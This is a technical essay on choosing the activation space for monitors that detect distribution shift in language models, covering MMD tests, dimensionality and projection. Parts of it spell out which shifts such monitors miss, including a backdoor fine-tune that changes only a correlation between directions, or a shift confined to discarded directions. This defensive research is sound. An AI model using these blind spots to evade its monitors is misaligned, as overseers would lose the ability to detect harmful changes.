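# Choosing the representation space in which to monitor model activations for distribution shift

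## What an activation monitor compares

An activation monitor is a program that records a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. It compares recent activations with a reference sample from a period its operators trust and raises an alarm when the two differ. A distribution shift has occurred when new activations no longer come from the distribution that produced the reference sample. Such a monitor is useful because nobody can list in advance every way a model might go wrong, and a general test for change can work without such a list. Before any test runs, someone has to decide which activations to compare and in what form. This choice defines the monitored space and largely determines which changes the monitor can detect.

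### Activations, layers and tokens

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between tokens' vectors, processes each vector separately, and adds the results to the vectors. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input.

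OLMo-2 7B, an open model from Allen AI, has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per residual-stream vector, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces about 131 million numbers. The seven open models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have between 1,600 and 5,376 coordinates per vector.

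The individual coordinates may not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The natural unit is therefore a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates. Different layers can store different information in different parts of the stream, and a single attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions. A change in what one component does may therefore affect only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional stream.

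### Inputs, model and behaviour

An activation depends on the input and on the model's weights, so its distribution can shift when either changes.

Inputs change all the time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. They scored the overlap between groups of prompts with an index called MAUVE, on which values near 0 mean a large shift. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places. Models trained on one group's prompts lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons on another group's prompts to models trained on that other group's data. Input shifts like these can hurt performance, but many input shifts are benign, meaning that they do no harm. For example, activations change when the school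 year starts and homework questions increase, and a sensitive monitor will flag that benign shift too.

Editing the model's weights changes the activations it produces for the same prompt. The most common edit is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *Hopscotch* (2025) measured the effect of a cruder edit, removing attention blocks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 19, the distance between the original and altered activations was 0.26 on the MMD scale (defined below), and it fell to 0.11 after a rescaling meant to compensate for the removal. These distances don't measure how far ordinary fine-tuning would move the activations.

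Operators care about a model's behaviour, which they can test from outputs alone. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, compares the tools that a model picks in response to fixed prompts. An activation monitor tracks behaviour only indirectly, and activations and behaviour don't always change together. If a fine-tune alters only layers above the monitored one, the monitored activations on any given prompt stay identical while the answer changes. In live traffic, a difference in activations can come from changes in the model or in the inputs. Operators can separate the two by running the same fixed prompts through the model every week, since any systematic difference must then come from the model or the software that runs it.

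### One input or a whole batch

The simplest monitor gives every input an anomaly score, a number that says how far it lies from the reference sample. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that make decisions, averages the final-layer activations over the tokens that describe the current situation and measures the distance from that average to its nearest neighbours in a reference pool. Another common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation $x$ lies from the reference mean $\mu$ in units of the reference sample's own spread:

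$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose reference activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, uncorrelated direction. A displacement of 10 along the first gives a distance of 1, and a displacement of 1 along the second gives a distance of 10. With 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the usual estimate of it has no inverse unless the reference sample contains at least 4,097 activations.

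Researchers usually evaluate anomaly detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. Because AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, a detector with a good AUROC can still be useless at the strict threshold an operator would want.

Scoring inputs one at a time works poorly when no single input is unusual. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies attackers who send a commercial model many ordinary-looking queries and train a copy on the answers. On individual queries, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.70, and a text-anomaly detector called DATE reached 0.495, which is about chance. Comparing whole windows of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic caught every window made up purely of attack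 queries, 93.7% of those with one attack query in ten, and 59.0% of those with one in twenty, with false alarms on 0.3% of benign windows. Detection depended heavily on window size. On five of the paper's fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with one attack query in twenty when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when it held 100. The detector uses vectors from a separate sentence encoder instead of the target model's activations, so I expect the general advantage of comparing windows to carry over better than these specific detection rates.

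A batch comparison can miss a single unusual input, such as one jailbreak prompt among 1,500 ordinary ones, because it barely moves the average. A per-input score may flag that prompt immediately. Batch comparison works better when the proportions of familiar inputs change. If users who once asked about many topics begin to ask only about tax, every prompt still falls within the range of the reference sample, so no anomaly score rises even though the distribution has narrowed to one topic.

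Some monitors combine per-input scores with a batch test. One of the baselines in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) computes a Mahalanobis-type score for each input, then tests whether the scores in the new batch have the same distribution as the reference scores. Because this batch test runs in a one-dimensional space, it cannot detect a shift that doesn't change the distribution of scores, no matter how far the activations have moved.

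### The two-sample test

The batch comparison is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. It takes $m$ activations from the reference sample and $n$ from a new window of traffic, and computes from them one number, the statistic, that tends to be large when the batches differ. To decide how large is too large, analysts commonly use a permutation test, which Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, lay out roughly as follows:

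1. Compute the statistic on the real reference sample and the real window.
2. Pool all $m+n$ activations, shuffle them, call the first $m$ "reference" and the rest "window", and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, which gives the range of values that arise when the labels mean nothing.
4. Put the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values (for a 5% false-alarm rate) and raise an alarm if the real statistic exceeds it.

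The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. The procedure controls it because the pooled data are exchangeable when both batches come from the same distribution (Schrab, 2025, *A Unified View of Optimal Kernel Hypothesis Testing*). Every ordering is then equally likely, so the real split is like any other shuffle. This holds for any statistic, sample size and number of dimensions. People often run 500 to 2,000 shuffles, though Schrab notes that his theoretical guarantees need only 192 when both error rates are 5%. Control of the false-alarm rate fails if the shuffled items depend on one another, as tokens from the same conversation do, so the safe unit to shuffle is the conversation.

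The contents of the reference sample also matter. When Liu and colleagues contaminated their benign pool with 1% attack queries, the false alarm rate stayed at 1.1%, but detection of windows with one attack query in twenty fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of clean windows.

Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a given shift has occurred, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Reddi and colleagues estimate it by simulation, repeatedly drawing a batch from each of two different distributions, running the test, and counting the share of alarms. No test has high power against every shift. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the "new" distribution picks at random from a million points drawn from the reference distribution. The two distributions differ, but a window of 1,000 draws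 from the new one has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is indistinguishable from a reference sample.

The statistic that recurs most in this field is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues developed into a test. It starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^{2}}{\gamma^{2}}\right),$$

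which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets. The sample estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^{2}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the reference sample plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both samples come from the same distribution, these terms cancel except for sampling noise, which can make the estimate negative. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

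*A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) shows that the MMD goes to zero, even when the distributions differ, if the bandwidth $\gamma$ is far too small or far too large. Every pair of points looks unrelated when $\gamma$ is too small and the same when it is too large. A common fix is the median heuristic, which sets $\gamma$ to the median distance between pairs of points. MMD values also have no common scale. For example, multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*, 2026). A larger MMD at one layer than at another is therefore weak evidence that more has changed there, and it is sounder to compare the power of the test at each layer.

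### The choice of space

These methods work on whatever vectors they are given. Choosing a space means choosing how to map the raw activations, all 131 million numbers for that one prompt, to the vector that the test compares, and this choice has several parts.

The designer of an activation monitor first picks one or more layers, then decides how to handle the token positions. *SHIFT-JEV* averages over tokens, while *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* takes the vectors at full stops. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) keeps the tokens separate and tests those of a model's response against those of its prompt. Scaling determines how much each direction counts. The designer can leave the vectors unchanged, scale them to the same length, or whiten them, which means rescaling the space so that the reference sample has unit variance in every direction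 and no correlations. A projection keeps some directions and maps the rest to zero, so no later test can detect a shift along the discarded directions. Finally, the designer can replace the coordinates with learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) mentions in passing that two-sample tests can give different results in different spaces. For a safety monitor, this dependence on the space is most of the problem. The operator wants both statistical power and faithfulness, which is the degree to which an alarm in the monitored space indicates a change in the model's safety-relevant behaviour and the absence of one rules out such a change.

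Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, and its activations are whitened and roughly Gaussian. An update makes the model more willing to deceive its users, but its only effect at this layer is to move the average activation by 1 along a single direction. The change would be easy to detect along that direction, since the mean of 100 new inputs would land about ten standard errors from its old value. In the full space, the squared distance between two unrelated reference activations averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. Between an old activation and a new one, it averages 8,193. A Gaussian-kernel test uses these distances, and it loses power as the dimension grows. The operator could reduce the space to ten directions and regain power against changes within them. But if the direction that moved is at right angles to all ten, the test will miss the change no matter how many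 inputs it uses.

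## How kernel tests lose power as dimension grows

In the 4,096-dimensional example, a shift of 1 barely changed the distances between activations, which are all that a Gaussian-kernel test uses. Reddi and colleagues wrote their 2014 paper to refute the then-common belief that such tests cope well with any number of dimensions. They argued that people had mistakenly confused estimating the MMD with testing whether it is zero, and had compared dimensions in a way that made the problem easier as the dimension grew.

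### Estimating is not testing

Gretton and colleagues proved that the sample estimate of the squared MMD approaches the true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the dimension. But this does not help a test if the true value shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. In an example worked out below, the true squared MMD is 0.00009. An estimator that always returned 0 would be off by only 0.00009, but a test based on it would never detect a shift.

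The confusion comes naturally from the Gaussian case, where estimating the mean takes more data than testing whether it is zero. For the MMD, testing is harder than estimation.

### A fair comparison across dimensions

Measuring how a test's power changes with dimension requires deciding what counts as the same shift in 1 dimension and in 4,096. Suppose the reference distribution is a Gaussian centred at the origin with the same noise in every direction, and the new distribution differs only in its mean. If the new mean is 1 in one dimension, it could be $(1,0,\dots,0)$ or $(1,1,\dots,1)$ in 4,096. Gretton and colleagues used $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and found that power barely fell as dimension grew. Another 2012 paper, by an overlapping group, used $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and found that power fell fast. According to Reddi and colleagues, neither paper justified its choice.

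They propose holding the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence constant as dimension grows. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probability densities, and it measures how much evidence each draw would give to someone who knew both distributions. For two Gaussians with noise $\sigma$ in every direction and means that differ by $\delta$, it equals $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$, the shift $(1,0,\dots,0)$ has a KL divergence of 0.5 in any dimension, while the shift $(1,1,\dots,1)$ has a KL divergence of $d/2$, which is 2,048 when $d=4{,}096$. The means are then 64 noise units apart, and someone who knew both distributions could tell from a single activation which one it came from.

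A Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, so rotating the space changes nothing, and in 4096 dimensions a shift of $(1,1,\dots,1)$ is equivalent to one of $(64,0,\dots,0)$. The dispute is therefore about the length of the shift, not how many coordinates it touches. The constant-KL standard seems right for changes confined to a few directions, which a monitor also has to catch. It would be too harsh if changes got longer in wider models, as they would if a fine-tune moved every one of $d$ independent coordinates by a fixed amount, making the shift grow as $\sqrt d$.

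### How the MMD shrinks

The squared MMD between the two Gaussians has a simple form. The constants that Reddi and colleagues give match the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$, which differs from the earlier definition only by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in the bandwidth $\gamma$.

1. Two activations from the same distribution differ by a Gaussian vector with mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The average kernel value is $(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{-1/2}$ for one coordinate. For $d$ independent coordinates these factors multiply, which gives $A=(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{-d/2}$.
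2. An old and a new activation differ by the same kind of vector plus $\delta$. This multiplies the average by $\exp\!\left(-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(2\gamma^2+4\sigma^2)\right)$.
3. The squared MMD is the two within-batch averages minus twice the between-batch average, or $2A\left[1-\exp\!\left(-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(2\gamma^2+4\sigma^2)\right)\right]$.

When the shift is small compared with the bandwidth, $1-e^{-x}\approx x$, and the result is

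$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\gamma^2\left(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2\right)^{d/2+1}}.$$

For a shift of length 1, noise $\sigma=1$ and bandwidth $\gamma=\sigma\sqrt d$, the squared MMD is about 0.033 when $d=10$ and about 0.00009 when $d=4{,}096$. The KL divergence is 0.5 in both cases.

Tuning the bandwidth cannot make this value large, because the formula peaks at exactly $\gamma=\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 64 here. The median heuristic picks a bandwidth of the same order, since the typical distance between two activations is $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$, or about 90. Bandwidths that are too small shrink the squared MMD far more than ones that are too large. With $\gamma=8$ the squared MMD is about $6\times10^{-30}$, and with $\gamma=4{,}096$ it is about $6\times10^{-8}$. In Reddi and colleagues' simulations with Gaussian data, the median heuristic also gave the highest power, but power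 fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

The median heuristic can fail in other settings. Reddi and colleagues also studied data whose coordinates follow Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, with the matching Laplace kernel. There the best bandwidth grows in proportion to $d$, but the heuristic picks one proportional to $\sqrt d$, so the MMD shrinks exponentially in a power of the dimension. The cause appears to be that the heuristic takes the median of Euclidean distances, whereas the kernel in their derivation uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which grows as $d$. Taking the median of the distance that the kernel uses would give a bandwidth of the right order.

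As the dimension $d$ grows, the squared MMD shrinks faster for changes in variance than for changes in mean. At the median bandwidth, it falls as $1/d^2$ if one direction's variance rises from 1 to 4 and everything else stays the same, compared with $1/d$ for a mean shift.

### The noise shrinks too

The random error in an MMD estimate also depends on dimension, so a small MMD does not by itself imply low power. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the obstacles to a proper power calculation. Suppose each batch holds 100 activations. At $d=10$, the squared MMD is 0.033 and its standard error is about 0.003, so the test will almost always raise an alarm. At $d=4{,}096$, the squared MMD is 0.00009 and its standard error is about 0.00016. The signal is about 370 times smaller and the noise about 20 times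 smaller, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 20, roughly the square root of the increase in dimension.

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, turn this into an expression for power. Let each batch hold $n$ activations and let $\Psi=\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ be the length of the shift in noise units. For large $d$,

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\Psi^2/\sqrt8-z_\alpha\sqrt d}{\sqrt{d+n\Psi^2}}\right),$$

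where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $z_\alpha$ is the threshold for the chosen false-alarm rate (1.645 for 5%). When $n\Psi^2$ is much smaller than $d$, this simplifies to $\Phi\!\left(n\Psi^2/\sqrt{8d}-z_\alpha\right)$. Power then depends on $n\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(\sigma^2\sqrt d)$, so four times as many dimensions require twice as many activations.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of activations each batch needs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The top row gives this number for an ordinary two-sided test along a single direction known to contain the whole shift.

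| Dimensions tested | Shift of 1 noise unit | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direction known) | 16 | 63 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 30 | 120 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 78 | 310 | 7,800 |
| 4,096 | 460 | 1,800 | 46,000 |

The size of the shift matters more than the dimension. Going from 10 dimensions to 4,096 multiplies the required sample size by about 15, while cutting the shift to a tenth multiplies it by 100. Sample sizes again count conversations, so 460 means 460 conversations. The variance formula in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) implies that using a reference sample far larger than the window, instead of one the same size, roughly halves the window needed to detect a small shift.

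Reducing the computation in a kernel test can increase the amount of data it needs. The full MMD estimate compares every pair of activations, so its computation grows as $n^2$. A linear-time version compares each activation with only a few others, and Ramdas and colleagues find that its power is about $\Phi\!\left(\sqrt n\,\Psi^2/\sqrt{8d+8\Psi^2}-z_\alpha\right)$. Detecting a shift of 1 noise unit in 4,096 dimensions then takes about 200,000 activations per batch, compared with 460 for the full estimate.

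The 2015 paper also explains why overly large bandwidths are less harmful than the MMD values suggest. In 4,096 dimensions, squared distances cluster within a few percent of 8,192. The kernel's exponential curve is almost straight over such a narrow range, so the test effectively measures the squared distance between the two means. A larger bandwidth flattens the line, which shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. Ramdas and colleagues prove that power against a mean shift does not depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is well above the median choice. Their proof does not cover the median choice itself, but their simulations suggest the result holds there too.

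The MMD test is as powerful against mean shifts as high-dimensional tests designed only for them. Ramdas and colleagues also prove that when the noise is equal in every direction, no test can guarantee higher power against every shift of a given length. Their lower bound matches their power expression, including the constants. The factor of $\sqrt d$ therefore comes from not knowing the direction of the shift. Projecting onto the right direction would remove it, but replacing the MMD with another general test will not.

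### Differences that small samples hide

In high dimensions, a Gaussian-kernel MMD test with realistic sample sizes misses entire kinds of difference, although it can in principle detect any difference. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study permutation tests when the dimension grows much faster than the sample size. They prove that MMD tests with Gaussian or Laplace kernels mainly detect differences in the means and in total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates). If both match and the sample size grows slowly with the dimension, the test's power falls to its false-alarm rate or below.

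Small changes in variance can be hard to detect even when they alter the total variance. In simulations with 500 dimensions and batches of 70 and 30, Zhu and Shao raised the standard deviation of some coordinates by 5%. The MMD tests had very little power, while two other tests designed to detect changes in scale found the difference.

Using the sum of absolute coordinate differences as the distance helps in some of these cases, because the test can then detect a change in the distribution of individual coordinates even if their means and variances stay the same. For example, it can detect a Gaussian coordinate becoming one that is always $+1$ or $-1$. This advantage is fragile for activations, because rotating the residual stream changes the individual coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. Like the other tests, this one also misses shifts that change the relationships between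 coordinates but not their individual distributions.

Such a change could matter for safety. Suppose a fine-tune plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. One direction in the activations marks the trigger phrase and another marks compliance. The fine-tune could change only the correlation between them, so that they rise together but each varies as much as before.

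Yan and Zhang work out how much data brings such differences back into view. Let $N$ be the total number of activations in both batches:

- If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the test detects differences in means and total variance only.
- If $N$ grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, it can also detect differences in the covariance matrix, provided they are large enough.
- Differences in third and higher moments, such as skewness, require $N$ to grow at least as fast as $d^{3/2}$.

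For $d=4{,}096$, $\sqrt d$ is 64 and $d^{3/2}$ is about 262,000. These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but they show that a window of 1,000 activations is in the range where the test detects only large covariance changes. With two batches of 500 whitened activations and a Gaussian kernel with squared bandwidth $d$, Yan and Zhang's formula gives 80% power when about 8,000 pairs of directions go from no correlation to a correlation of 0.5. That is a small fraction of the space's 8.4 million pairs, but the backdoor in the example changes only one pair.

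### How many dimensions activations fill

These results treat activations as if they filled the space fairly evenly, and they do not. For unequal variances, Ramdas and colleagues replace $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ in the simplified power formula with $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$, the square root of the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. This connects power to a common measure of effective dimension, the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) defines as

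$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

The participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}$ equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ if every direction has the same variance. If $v=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the average variance, weighted towards the directions that vary most, then $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}=v\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. The square-root law therefore still holds with $\mathrm{PR}$ in place of $d$, as long as the shift is measured relative to $v$. The proof assumes that no small group of directions dominates the variance, and real activations may violate this assumption.

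*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined the vectors that a single layer adds to the residual stream of a Llama model for 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text, and found that they cluster around 500 to 800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If the monitored activations had a participation ratio of 650, detecting a shift of 1 noise unit would take about 190 activations per batch instead of 460, a moderate reduction. However, the whole stream sums the outputs of many layers, so it could fill more dimensions than any one layer's output.

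Estimates of intrinsic dimension are far lower. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the manifold, a possibly curved surface, near which the data lie. A popular estimator called TwoNN estimates it from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which gets closer to 1 as the dimension grows. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds values of 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that in its larger models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers and stays orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates.

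An intrinsic dimension of 20 is compatible with a linear count of 650, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but needs three straight axes to contain it. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that measures of dimension quantify different properties and need not agree.

A kernel test can benefit from low intrinsic dimension even when the manifold containing the data is unknown. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, Cheng and Xie (2021) prove that if both distributions lie on the same $r$-dimensional manifold, the power guarantee depends on $r$ rather than the number of coordinates. One of their examples is an image of a handwritten 8, rotated by a random angle. Raising the resolution adds thousands of pixels, but the test keeps its power because only the angle varies.

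The guarantee covers any smooth difference between two densities, but the amount of data it requires grows quickly with $r$. For the smoothest densities in the theory, the smallest detectable squared difference shrinks as $n^{-4/(r+8)}$, so with $r=20$, halving that difference takes 128 times as much data. The bandwidth must also shrink as the sample grows, and on handwritten digits Cheng and Xie got better results with bandwidths much smaller than the median. A large bandwidth doesn't hurt a monitor tuned for mean shifts, so the best bandwidth depends on the kind of change the operator expects.

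The result also assumes that noise off the manifold is below roughly $\gamma/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, which is 1/64 of the bandwidth when $d=4{,}096$. None of the intrinsic-dimension estimates establishes that activations have so little noise. A harmful fine-tune might also push activations off the reference manifold, where the theorem does not apply.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues from theory and experiments that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows how much the estimate depends on the sample. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every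 layer. The order reversed when both groups had 25 distinct words and 400 examples of each word. With few distinct words, a point's neighbours are mostly the same word in other contexts, so the estimator measures the variation of that one word, whereas with many it measures the spread of the vocabulary. An operator who wants to know the effective dimension of a monitored space should therefore estimate it from the monitor's own reference traffic.

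Whitening the activations can also undo the advantage of a low effective dimension. It gives every direction unit variance, including those that had almost none, so the participation ratio of a whitened 4,096-dimensional space is 4,096. Leaving the activations unwhitened keeps the effective dimension low, but a shift along a low-variance direction then has little effect compared with the noise in the high-variance directions.

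## What a projection gains and what it discards

The usual remedy for the loss of power in high dimensions is to project the activations onto a smaller space before testing them. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Two-sample tests lose power as the dimension grows.
2. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and even their effective dimension may be in the hundreds.
3. The shift that matters to the operator survives the projection.
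4. A test in the projected space will therefore have more power against that shift.

The first two premises hold, although for mean shifts power falls only with the square root of the effective dimension. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is often left unstated. The third can also be partly true, since a projection can keep all, part or none of a shift.

### The break-even rule

The simplified power formula from Ramdas and colleagues shows how large that fraction must be for a mean shift $\delta$, equal noise $\sigma$ in every direction, and batches of $n$ activations each.

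1. In the full space of $d$ dimensions, the test's signal-to-noise ratio is $n\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(\sigma^2\sqrt{8d})$.
2. Projecting onto $k$ perpendicular directions leaves the noise in each of them at $\sigma$. If the projection keeps a fraction $r$ of the squared length of the shift, then $r\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ remains.
3. The signal-to-noise ratio in the projected space is $nr\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(\sigma^2\sqrt{8k})$.
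4. The projection therefore multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $r\sqrt{d/k}$.

Projecting helps only if

$$r>\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With $d=4{,}096$ and $k=64$, a projection that keeps the whole shift improves the ratio by a factor of 8, and one that keeps a fraction $r$ below 0.125 makes it worse. Since $r$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the shift and the kept subspace, the projection breaks even at about 69 degrees. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 83 degrees from any given 64-dimensional subspace, which is past the break-even angle.

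The table gives the sample sizes this implies, calculated from the full power expression for a shift of 1 noise unit, 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. An unprojected test needs about 460 activations per batch.

| Fraction of the squared shift kept by 64 directions | Activations per batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 130 |
| 0.25 | 260 |
| 0.14 | 460 |
| 1/64 (average for a random projection) | 4,100 |
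| 0 | no number is enough |

The break-even point here is 0.14 instead of 0.125 because the simplified formula assumes a smaller shift. Either way, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. A perfect choice of 64 directions reduces each batch by about 400 activations, while a random one increases it by 3,600.

When the noise differs between directions, $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$, computed in each space, replaces $\sqrt d$ in the full space and $\sqrt k$ in the projected space. Discarding low-variance directions then removes very little noise, so the gain can be much smaller than $\sqrt{d/k}$.

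### Random projection

An operator who doesn't know where a shift will fall might pick the directions at random. When noise is equal in all directions, this is always a worse choice for power than keeping them all. A random projection keeps $k/d$ of the squared shift on average, so it multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping 64 of 4,096 directions divides the ratio by eight, and keeping 1,024 halves it. In return, the operator needs less storage and computation.

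The loss is smaller if the noise is uneven. For a Gaussian-kernel test without rescaling, a random projection onto $k$ directions multiplies the ratio by roughly $1/\sqrt{1+\mathrm{PR}/k}$, where PR is the participation ratio of the activations. If PR were 650, projecting onto 64 random directions would still reduce the ratio by a factor of about 3.3.

Random projection can help when it makes a different test possible. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) combines it with Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which measures the distance between two batch means relative to the data's spread, much as the Mahalanobis distance does for a single activation. Hotelling's test inverts the covariance matrix, which again requires more activations than coordinates. Projecting onto fewer dimensions than there are activations meets this requirement.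 The projected matrix also retains some information about correlations between coordinates, which the competing tests ignored.

Lopes and colleagues prove that their projected test beats a standard test that does not rescale, once the total sample is large enough compared with the participation ratio. When a few directions carry most of the variance, a shift in a random direction falls mostly where there is little noise. Hotelling's test takes advantage of this by dividing by the noise in each direction. The improvement comes from this rescaling, which the projection makes feasible. When the noise is equal in all directions, rescaling doesn't help, and the projected test performs worse than the standard one.

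The simulations used two batches of 50 points in 200 dimensions, with covariance matrices whose effective dimension ranged from 25 to 54. The projected test outperformed all the other tests, including the MMD, in the three settings with correlated coordinates. In the two settings without correlation, a test that rescales each coordinate separately did better. Activations probably resemble the correlated settings, since a model's important directions need not align with single coordinates.

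However, the theorems and simulations average over shifts that are equally likely to point in any direction, and fine-tuning doesn't shift activations in a random direction. If it moves them along directions in which they already vary a lot, dividing by the noise shrinks the shift, and the advantage can disappear.

### Shifts in the discarded directions

Suppose that the shift lies wholly in the discarded directions. If $P$ is the projection, then $P\delta=0$ and

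$$P(x+\delta)=Px$$

for every activation $x$. The projected data have exactly the same distribution before and after the change, whatever the noise looks like. Any test on them raises an alarm at its false-alarm rate and no more often, which Lopes and colleagues describe as "blind guessing". A monitor that runs weekly at a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm in two or three weeks of the year, with or without the change.

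Lopes and colleagues also give an inequality implying that projection can never increase the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance. So a projection never adds evidence of a shift, and at best it discards noise while keeping the existing evidence.

A projection is unlikely to hide a mean shift completely by chance, because a random direction almost always has some component in the kept subspace. But the shift can still go undetected if that component is small. In the table's example, if the projection keeps 0.1% of the shift's squared length, detecting the shift takes 64,000 activations per batch.

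Reducing activations to summary statistics discards information too. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, constructs a ring whose mean, covariance and fourth-order moments equal those of a filled disk. A monitor that compared only those quantities would not distinguish the two, although the ring's hole is nearly 30% as wide as the ring.

### Declining to project is also a choice

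Keeping every direction requires more data, but it avoids the shifts that a projection would make undetectable however much data is collected. It still doesn't give good power against every shift. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that any test has appreciable power in only a limited number of directions. The theorem covers tests of whether a batch came from a known distribution. An activation monitor has the harder task of comparing a batch with a finite reference sample, so the same limit applies.

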